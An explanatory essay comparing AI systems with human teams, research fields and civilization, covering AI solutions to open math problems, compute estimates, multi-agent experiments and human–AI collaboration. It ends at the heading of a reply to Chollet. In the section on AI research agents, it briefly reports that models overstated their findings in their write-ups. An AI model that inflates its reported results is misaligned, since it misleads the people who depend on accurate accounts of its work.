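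Tools can include another group's answer, such as the market price, or generative AI, which the MIT teams weren't allowed to use. That rule made sense in 2025, but it now excludes a tool that many mathematicians normally use in their work. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April.

Statistical corrections also count as tools. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven studies, describes one in which a model's Brier score of 0.0934 narrowly beat a human crowd's 0.0952. The researchers had adjusted the model's probabilities to improve their calibration, but not the crowd's. Without the adjustment, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

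Comparisons between AI and human groups need to count the attempts on both sides, including those made before the contest. If organisers enter 274 bots and report the best ten, some of the ten will have been lucky. Metaculus deals with this by choosing its bot team by performance on questions that the professionals don't answer, so luck in the selection doesn't carry over into the comparison. Announcements of AI successes in research rarely have such a safeguard. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies publicize successes and not failures, which leaves the success rate unknown.

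A contest's communication rules largely determine whether it tests a team or a collection of individuals. ForecastBench's superforecasters mostly worked alone, while Metaculus's professionals could talk to one another. A fair AI opponent for a team that talks would be a group of agents that can read and criticize one another's work. For a median of separate human forecasts, it would be a median of separate AI runs.

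Contest reports omit cost more often than any other condition. Adamczewski and Bloom give every AI system the same budget of $300 per problem, which makes the systems comparable with one another. In the MIT competition, a team of five people would cost $1,125 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour, or about $49 per problem. All eight teams would cost about $390 per problem, so their combined score of 35% would have cost eight times as much as the average team's 19%.

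People and AI systems given the same budget may take very different amounts of time. At $50 an hour, $300 buys six hours of one mathematician's work, which five mathematicians could finish in a little over an hour if the problem divides neatly. The same money may buy many AI runs that finish together in minutes. Limiting the AI to human speed would hide one of its advantages, but leaving its budget unlimited could make it look useful for work that people do more cheaply.

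## AI on problems that whole research fields had not solved

A problem that has stayed open for decades can test a machine against a whole research field, which the FrontierMath problems with known answers can't do. Specialists in many countries have had the chance to work on it, with access to one another's papers and earlier partial results. The field has already put in the time, and nobody could afford to hire it for half a century to compete with a machine.

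### How hard people had tried

Open problems vary enormously in how much effort people have put into solving them, and the less effort, the less demanding the test for a machine. When a machine solves an obscure problem, it may be one that no one had seriously tried to solve. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom wondered whether modern techniques could solve many of the more obscure ones. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site were relabeled from "open" to "solved", some of them because of solutions that were already years old.

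A problem's age can make the effort spent on it look larger than it was. If twenty people each spent a month on a problem every year for 80 years, the total would be about 133 person-years. DeepMind's bar for superintelligence, a large research field working for ten years, comes to about 200,000 person-years.

A problem's fame is also a rough guide to how much effort has gone into solving it. A famous problem attracts ambitious people, but it may deter a doctoral student who needs results within four years. Some conjectures are famous mainly because researchers find them useful as assumptions. A paper that assumes the Riemann hypothesis adds to the hypothesis's fame, even if the paper's author never tried to prove it.

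People's attempts may also be too similar. If nearly everyone in a field believes a conjecture, most of them will try to prove it. If the conjecture is false, even a thousand more attempts to prove it won't help. Kitcher's 20 chemists had the same problem when they all chose the more promising method.

### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the broadest count of recent results, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and checks which ones mathematicians or AI systems have resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

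An older estimate of the usual pace is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of those open today would still be open in a century. At that rate, 100 open problems should yield about 21 solutions in 34 years and about 0.35 in six months. The actual six-month number was about 90 times higher. The two lists contain different problems, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

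A problem can rank highly by mentions because it is a useful assumption, rather than because people worked on it, but some problems at the top of the list certainly attracted serious effort. The Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, solved it on 20 November. Because a person using AI produced that result, it compares humanity using AI to humanity without it.

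Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of what humans had produced over the previous decade. This doesn't support the suspicion that AI systems, which can search through far more cases than a person, mostly find counterexamples. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples, also about a fifth, among 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

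Unlike most announcements, the October collection includes the number of problems the model tried. OpenAI gave it about 4,000, and it produced results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI described 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems tried. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen. Of the results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

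### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square with sides one unit long give four such pairs, while arranging them as a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. A 2005 book that OpenAI quotes calls this possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry.

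For large n, Erdős used a square grid. On a grid with spacing 1, a point has only 4 neighbours at distance 1, but it has 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². At distance √1105 it has 32. If one shrinks the grid until that distance equals one unit, a very large grid of n points has almost 16n pairs at distance one, since each pair uses up one neighbour of two different points. Bigger grids allow distances with even more neighbours, but the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In symbols, for every positive ε, however small, the number of pairs is at most a constant times

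n^(1 + ε)

In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart, among n points in the plane, can't grow faster than n^(4/3). Many people wrote papers on the problem after that, but hardly anyone narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Over the same period, researchers made steady progress on Erdős's related problem of how many different distances a set of points must have.

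On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture. The model constructed an infinite family of point sets with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The new construction beats the old grid only for extremely large sets. With 10^100 points, n^0.014 is only about 25, and the grid still does far better. The construction nevertheless disproves the conjecture, which was about what happens as n grows without limit.

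Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Some of them published their reactions. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Fields Medalist Tim Gowers calling the solution a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first autonomously produced AI result that he found exciting in itself.

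The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) stresses that the model worked with ideas that people had already explored and written about. By its account, the model contributed by allowing for the possibility that Erdős was wrong and by applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample. The MAA adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. If its account is right, the field probably had the necessary ideas for some time but had put too few people on the unpopular side of the question. That makes the result less impressive as an invention, but it still counts in a comparison with the field, because spreading effort sensibly over unpopular ideas is part of a research field's job.

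### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT puzzle has n switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^n steps, which for 50 switches is about a million billion. Researchers had found faster methods. The one in *Faster k-SAT Algorithms Using Biased-PPSZ* (2019), by Thomas Dueholm Hansen and colleagues, takes about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.39n).

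Each improvement lowered the number in front of the n in the exponent. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit to this progress, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It holds that for some fixed c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles. Computer scientists then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

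OpenAI released an AI refutation on 26 October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out smaller factors, the algorithm takes

2^(constant × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps. What multiplies n here is no longer fixed. With logarithms to base 2, and taking the constant as 1 for illustration, it is 0.66 when n is 2^100 and 0.13 when n is 2^10,000. Since it keeps falling towards zero, it eventually drops below any c that a defender of ETH might name.

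Anthropic posted its own refutation a day later. According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens in the process, about as many words as a hundred long books.

Both companies supplied Lean proofs. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement expresses the intended result. Stefan Szeider did this for OpenAI's version in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it stated the result correctly, with a slightly weaker bound. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to study the proof for OpenAI. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month after the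 announcements. Experts in the field could evidently follow and improve the argument once they had it, but they had not discovered it themselves.

The Anthropic paper cites 92 earlier works, including Stephen Cook's 1971 paper on theorem-proving, from which the study of problems like 3-SAT grew, and a 2024 paper by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski on two conjectures that can't both be true. It also cites several works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that few people who study 3-SAT would have had reason to learn. The reference list is better evidence of what the finished paper relies on than of how the model found the idea. But the list fits Jones's account of the burden of knowledge, since a model trained on the literature of many specialities doesn't need help from a colleague who knows about octonions.

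The refutation will not help anyone solve a real puzzle. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's main algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^(10^10) switches. A second version, in the paper's appendix, also tries every setting for puzzles with fewer than 2^131,071 switches and conditions. No computer could store a puzzle large enough for either version to do anything else. Fortnow notes that other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, are as slow to solve as before, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra switches.

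A field's failure to find something is now weaker evidence that it doesn't exist. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a post he had drafted about two years earlier on why people believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and similar hypotheses. For each one, his first reason was that many people had looked for a fast algorithm without finding one. Three of the hypotheses he had trusted were refuted in October, while a fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

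How strong Gasarch's reason is depends on how likely people were to find an algorithm if one existed. If someone initially gives a 50% chance that it exists, and the field would have found it nine times out of ten, years of failure should reduce that chance to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If the field would have found it only one time in five, the chance falls only to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. People were wrong on three of these four questions, which suggests that the searches had been less thorough than people assumed. Solving a problem on which "everyone had failed" may therefore be somewhat easier than it sounds.

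### Credit for the Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe, among other things, the carriers of the strong nuclear force. They have calculated with it for decades without a proof that it is well defined. Jaffe and Witten wrote *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* to set out this problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution. A full solution must show that the theory exists in four dimensions and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero, known as the mass gap.

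On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of the first half. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. But in their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof relies on.

Failing to credit earlier work is unfair to the people who did it and makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a proof has ten difficult steps and physicists had already published eight of them. A machine that supplies the other two has still done something the field had not, but much less than the age of the problem suggests. Readers can judge the size of the machine's contribution only if the paper marks which steps were new. The proof checker Lean can't provide this information, because it checks whether each step follows, not who thought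 of it first.

Even careful attribution may leave out much of the earlier work that a solution draws on. Roman Sauer, whose comment appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer found it, along with two papers that had developed it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems from the October collection, and still called the solutions "deeply creative". Sauer could recognise the trick because it was so distinctive, but a habit of argument that hundreds of people share would be much harder to trace.

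### Research that AI agents did not manage

Two studies of AI research itself had the opposite result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes an attempt to have models invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

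In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers, who knew the questions best, rejected both results.

These studies are small and did not test the companies' strongest internal models, which produced the famous proofs. Epoch's comparison also favors the human side more than it appears to. Researchers try many training methods, and those that fail seldom become well known, so the method that represented the human side was one of the successes. The eight mathematics teams at MIT had a similar advantage when Epoch combined their answers.

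Even so, models of the same generation did strikingly well in mathematics, partly because solutions can be easy to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* now includes open problems chosen so that a computer program can tell whether a proposed solution works. A model can try thousands of ideas on such a problem and discard the bad ones. But easy checking can't explain everything, because a computer can also score a training method. Each trial of a training method takes money and computing time, and a good score on a small model may not carry over to a large one. The question in an open-ended project may also change as results come in. Someone then has to decide whether a result is interesting and how strongly to state it, and the models got those decisions wrong.

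### When the experiment sets the pace

Anthropic's model found its algorithm on 16 October, both companies had released proofs by the 27th, and human experts had simplified the argument by the 28th. A medical idea cannot become an accepted treatment in twelve days. Insilico Medicine, for example, used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, and announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) that the last major stage of testing had begun. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if things go well.

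Most of that time is spent recruiting patients and waiting to see how their lungs change. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test. An AI system that designed it in an afternoon would shorten the process from ten years to eight. It could save more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, since a failed trial wastes years, but researchers would still need trials to find out whether it had chosen well. In medicine, therefore, a machine could produce better ideas than everyone in the field, but proving that they were better would take several years of trials.

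### Beating a field and taking over its work

A machine that settles a question specialists have worked on for decades has outperformed a field at that task. In the case of ETH, specialists had published work on the question for 27 years. djbinder calls frontier AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems, and the count supports that description.

A machine that solves open problems is not necessarily better at mathematics than the field, because open problems are by definition the ones people failed to solve. If a field and a machine can each solve a random half of 1,000 problems, the field will leave 500 open, and the machine will solve about 250 of those. The field can also solve about 250 of the 500 problems that the machine can't, but a test that uses only open problems leaves those out. A fair comparison would also need problems that people have solved and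 the machine has never seen. Epoch used such problems, as did Kirgis and colleagues. Of the 4,000 problems behind the October collection, more than nine in ten went unsolved by both people and the machine.

Taking over a field's work would require much more than answering its questions. Erdős had to think of the unit distance question, and Impagliazzo and Paturi had to see that a guess about 3-SAT would organise an area of research. People also have to understand the results before they can use them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for anything in the October collection, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. He adds that people could also leave the understanding and the applications to AI. Human understanding of the results is incomplete so far. On the website that hosts Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT, contributors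 report how much of a text humans have understood, and the entry for this paper is "some parts".

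## AI built from human knowledge and run in many copies

The models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis had learned from the papers of the field they outperformed, and researchers in that field then simplified the proofs. More generally, people write the text that models learn from, and the models' results quickly become part of what people know, so AI and civilization are not separate competitors.

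### Models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that because large models depend on human knowledge, we should not think of them mainly as intelligent agents. It compares them with writing, print and internet search, which give people access to what others have found out, and with markets and bureaucracies, which condense what many people know into something manageable, such as a price. A large model summarizes an enormous body of text and also lets people rework it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. A job applicant who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

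On this view, asking whether a model is smarter than a person is a bit like asking whether a library is smarter than a person. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the article, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

The argument assumes that people find things out and technologies pass them on. Farrell and colleagues say that people can perceive a changing world and revise their theories about it, while a large model has no conception of truth and only produces likely text. They accept that an artificial system could in principle seek the truth as people do, but in 2025 they thought all artificial systems were very far from doing so and that making large models bigger wouldn't help.

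Recent results are hard to reconcile with that last judgment. AI could not have retrieved the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, because nobody had written it down. Genewein and colleagues also list discoveries outside mathematics, including one in which AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. The programmers had missed these flaws, so the AI did more than pass on what they knew.

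A defender of the cultural view could reply that older technologies also produce things nobody knew. No trader knows what tin should cost before the market sets a price, and Farrell and colleagues themselves expected large models to reveal patterns that no individual could see. The defender could add that in mathematics the proof checker Lean, not the model, often separates true from false. In that case, the machine in the comparison is the model together with its checker, and that system can tell a valid proof from an invalid one. The cultural view still describes well where models come from and much of what people use them for, but it doesn't show that they can only transmit existing knowledge.

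*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) restates the main claim but acknowledges that its focus on language models downplays scientific uses such as protein folding.

AI models may also continue to depend on human work. Farrell and colleagues point to an old tension between people who produce information and companies that distribute it, since each needs the other but wants to pay it less. If chatbots take away the income of the journalists and researchers whose work they are trained on, later models may have less new human work to learn from. This would matter less for a model that can test its own output, as in mathematics, than for one that needs information about recent events, such as a council meeting.

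### What exact copying makes possible

Unlike a library, a model can do work, and its operator can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with computing power. Even a single system would benefit from some, such as reading several books in seconds or holding far more in working memory than a person can. Others mainly change what a group of systems can do.

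| What the group needs | Human organization | Copies of one AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Another worker with the same experience | Train someone for years, with a different result each time | Copy the weights and the memory |
| A break of several months | Staff forget things or take other jobs | Save the state and resume from the same point |
| Everyone to learn what one member learned | Explain it in words | Copy the record, or share changes to the weights |
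| Faster work | Hire people and divide up the work | Use faster chips, or more of them |

Copies of an AI model can learn from each other's practice by sharing changes to their weights. Suppose a thousand copies each practise on a different problem. For each problem, the training procedure calculates small adjustments to the weights that would have improved the answer. The operator averages these adjustments across the thousand problems and applies the result to every copy, so each one learns from a thousand problems after working on only one. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, and AI models can do it only if they are built alike.

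Sharing records is simpler but can mislead. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn what causes what. For example, if a doctor gives the strongest drug to the sickest patients, a system that reads only the doctor's records could conclude that the drug kills people.

Cultural evolution also works differently when copying is exact. In Henrich's model, a population loses a skill when learners' copying errors outweigh their lucky improvements. An AI model can be copied without loss, so one stored copy can preserve a skill that might otherwise take thousands of human learners to maintain. But all improvement in Henrich's model comes from variation, so a million identical copies would stay at the same level unless they tried different things and kept what worked. Evans and colleagues describe how an agent might do this by starting new copies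 of itself, giving each a different part of the task and combining the results.

Genewein and colleagues also report a reason to doubt that more communication is always better. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, general ideas because they can exchange so little information. Someone who can say only a few words a second has to find the words that matter. Machines that can send each other everything may need such ideas less, though models trained on human writing seem to pick up many of them.

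The number of copies anyone can run depends on cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They warn that newer models may need much more computing power, which would offset some of the saving.

### Counting brains against chips

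A rough way to compare the size of the two sides is to estimate how many human brains the world's AI chips could match in raw computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the computation needed to match one brain. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal each other. Each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 arithmetic operations. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 operations a second, and the high ones 10^17. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough.

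Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales of AI chips by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common type. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of these were running at that point. One H100 can in theory perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Together the running chips could therefore perform

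16 million × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 operations a second

| Operations a second to match one brain | Brains that the running chips could match |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.2 billion |
| 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^17 | 320,000 |
| 10^21 | 32 |

The last row uses a much higher estimate by the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, who attributes far more processing to each nerve cell. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* disputes Dettmers's reasoning and treats the question as open. With Carlsmith's middle figure, the chips match about 0.4% of humanity. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of computing power tripled in 2025, and if it tripled again in 2026, every number in the right-hand column would triple too. The uncertainty about the brain is much larger than that. Even Carlsmith's own range covers a factor of 10,000, because nobody knows how much of the detail in a nerve cell matters for thinking.

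The count is an even worse guide to ability. Carlsmith's figures assume the right software, and the same chip can run a model that proves theorems or one that recommends videos. According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total. Chips also rarely reach their rated speed, because they spend time waiting for data. Human ability depends on shared learning as well as the number of brains, since 32 million people who had never learned from one another couldn't build a toaster.

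A more practical measure is how many copies of a model the chips could run. Suppose a model needs 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word and writes 50 of these a second. Each copy would need 10^13 operations a second, so the chips could run 3.2 billion copies at their rated speed. The real number would be much lower, and it would not measure what the copies could achieve together.

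### Two million agents who rarely answer

More than two million AI agents post on Moltbook, a social network made for them. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to study whether a population of this size becomes collectively intelligent without anyone organizing it. They added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, to post tasks for the others to respond to.

For the hardest task, Li and colleagues posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely difficult academic questions. Other agents ignored 98.4% of the posts and commented on only 35, and most of their comments were superficial or irrelevant. Only three discussions produced the correct answer, which is 0.14% of all the questions. Two of the models that most often power agents on the site did far better alone. GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%.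 Even on the 35 questions that drew comments, the two models alone got five and seven right, compared with three for the discussions.

The main obstacle was that agents often didn't reply, rather than that they lacked ability. In an easier task, Li and colleagues scattered the facts of a school arithmetic problem across several comments, so an agent had to combine them. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply from other agents, but 11 of the 12 attempts at an answer were correct. Another task only required agents to continue a count, yet 35 of the 50 posts got no reply.

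The experiment is good evidence that having many agents isn't enough to produce collective intelligence. It is weaker evidence about what agents could do as a group, because the agents on Moltbook had no particular reason to answer, whereas a company with two million employees would assign the problem to someone. Li and colleagues also didn't post the questions on a human social network, where an obscure chemistry problem might have gotten no better response.

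*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tested agents with assigned jobs. In one task there were 12 possible answers and 16 cards, each of which narrowed down the options. Every agent saw only a few cards and wrote down the information on them. The system checked these notes against the cards and gave a combined table to a final agent, which chose the answer. The group was right 26% of the time when three agents saw two cards each, and every time when four agents together saw all 16. Small models organized this way beat a model almost nine times their size by 58 percentage points, with the same number of model calls on both sides.

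The larger model had only partial views of the cards, and reasoning can't recover a card that a model never sees. Han therefore doesn't claim that small models beat large ones in general. Stasser and Titus's student groups had a similar problem with facts that only one member knew.

Other tests in the same study compared stronger models with and without such rules, on tasks that a capable model could solve from the raw records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rules in three tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained a little, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot. There were only ten trials per test, but the pattern makes sense because better models need less help sorting evidence. Rules that bring in missing evidence remain useful however good the model is.

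Fan and colleagues cite findings that a group's performance stops improving or falls beyond a certain number of agents, because the agents have too much information to deal with. To compare a group with a single agent on the same computing budget, they divide the group's performance by the single agent's. If the group solves 60 problems and the single agent solves 50, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio below 1 means that the single agent did better with the same computing power.

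### A debate inside one model

The claim by Evans and colleagues that a single model can hold something like a debate rests on a more detailed study, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 8,262 problems to several models and used another model to look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 posed and answered its own questions about 35 percentage points more often than DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the same training in reasoning, and switched between points of view about 21 points more often. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning.

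To test whether the conversational style helps, Kim and colleagues used a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They located a pattern of activity in the model that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and changed its strength while the model solved number puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy across 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%. Weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

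The intervention is stronger evidence than the comparison between models, because the models differ in many ways. But the intervention also made the model check its work and abandon bad attempts more often, so the "debate" may just be careful self-correction. Kim and colleagues estimate that most of the gain didn't come through such checking, though their estimate depends on a statistical model of how the behaviours affect one another.

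### Why similar models make similar mistakes

Copies of one model are alike, so they can share what they learn, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. A vote among all the copies will correct an arithmetic slip made by a few of them, but not something false that the model has learned, because most copies will vote for it. Combining different models helps less than one might hope, since they learned from much of the same text.

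In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured this similarity across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys, because two models that both answer such a question correctly would be counted as making the same error.

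Models also give similar answers when there is no single right one. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or a weaver. Over a wider set of open-ended requests, answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, on a scale where 1 means practically the same content.

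When errors correlate, a larger crowd soon stops helping, as with the team of 274 forecasting bots that did worse than the ten best. Telling one copy to act as a critic and another as an optimist changes what they write but gives them no new information. In one of Han's tests, several reports repeated the same false clue, and neither voting nor debate removed the mistake. Checking each report against the original record removed it, and the small models that could do this beat the larger one by 68 percentage points. A group of copies therefore gains more from a laboratory result or a proof checker than from many more opinions. People who learned from different sources can help in a similar way.

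### What people still add

People working with an AI system don't always do better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether combining people with an AI improved accuracy depended a great deal on which was better alone. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. People who were good at the task apparently also knew better when to ignore the AI.

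A person who reviews an AI system's answers can make them less accurate. Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the reviewer corrects 6 of the 10 mistakes. If the reviewer also overrules 10 correct answers, the number of correct answers falls to 86. The reviewer has useful knowledge, but the answers would be more accurate without the review.

The 106 experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most tested AI that is now obsolete. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, in which the machine alone does best. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial of 50 doctors by Ethan Goh and colleagues, already suggested this. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

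Answers from people and AI can be combined without letting either side overrule the other. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues, combined diagnoses that doctors and five language models had made separately for 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Doctors often had the correct diagnosis when the models missed it, so even people who are less accurate than the AI can improve a group if they make different mistakes.

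AI can also replace some of what a colleague contributes. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. Individuals with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Pairs with AI did no better on average than individuals with AI, but more of their ideas ranked in the top tenth, so a second person still seemed to help in producing outstanding ideas.

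The largest trial of AI support in medicine tested breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. For half of them, an AI system assessed the scan first. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, guided by the AI's marks. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. According to interim results, AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

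These percentages make the improvement look somewhat larger than its known benefit to patients. With AI, screening found 338 cancers and another 82 were diagnosed before the next screening, so screening found 80.5% of the 420 total. Without AI, screening found 262 and another 93 were diagnosed before the next screening, so it found 73.8% of 355. With AI, 76 more cancers were found at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed before the next one, and that difference of 11 is small enough to be due to chance. Some of the other 65 may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught, or that would never have caused harm.

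The trial shows that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it. It can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone, because no group of women had their scans read only by AI.

People still contribute in 2026, but less often by being better at the task. They know things that nobody has written down, such as which steamer is sailing half-empty, in Hayek's example, or what a patient is afraid to tell a chatbot. They also make different mistakes from the models, which is useful if someone combines the answers sensibly. In mathematics, people still check whether an AI system's formal proof establishes the intended result and whether it credits earlier work.

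## Whether AI must surpass civilization before it can outpace it

Because AI depends on human knowledge for its training and on human industry for its chips, some researchers conclude that no AI system could suddenly outpace civilization. The best-known version of this argument is an essay François Chollet published in November 2017, first as *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* and later as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He was arguing against I. J. Good's idea that machines would design ever better machines until they far surpassed people.

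### Chollet's argument

The essay comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. Intelligence depends on its situation. Every mind suits a particular body, environment and set of problems, and no mind is good at problems in general.
2. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions.
3. Surroundings therefore limit what people achieve more than their brains do, which is why people with extremely high IQs rarely have extreme power or success.
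4. Billions of people have lived, and no single brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Only civilization can do that, over many generations.
5. Civilization already uses its tools to make better tools, but bottlenecks keep its progress roughly linear.

Chollet concludes that a machine more intelligent than any person would be one more contributor to civilization. He argues that, like a person, it could not design something more intelligent than itself, so it would not set off an intelligence explosion.

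The fourth premise matters most, because someone could accept everything Chollet believes about books and tools and still think that a single machine could do what people need a whole civilization to do.

### Yudkowsky's reply

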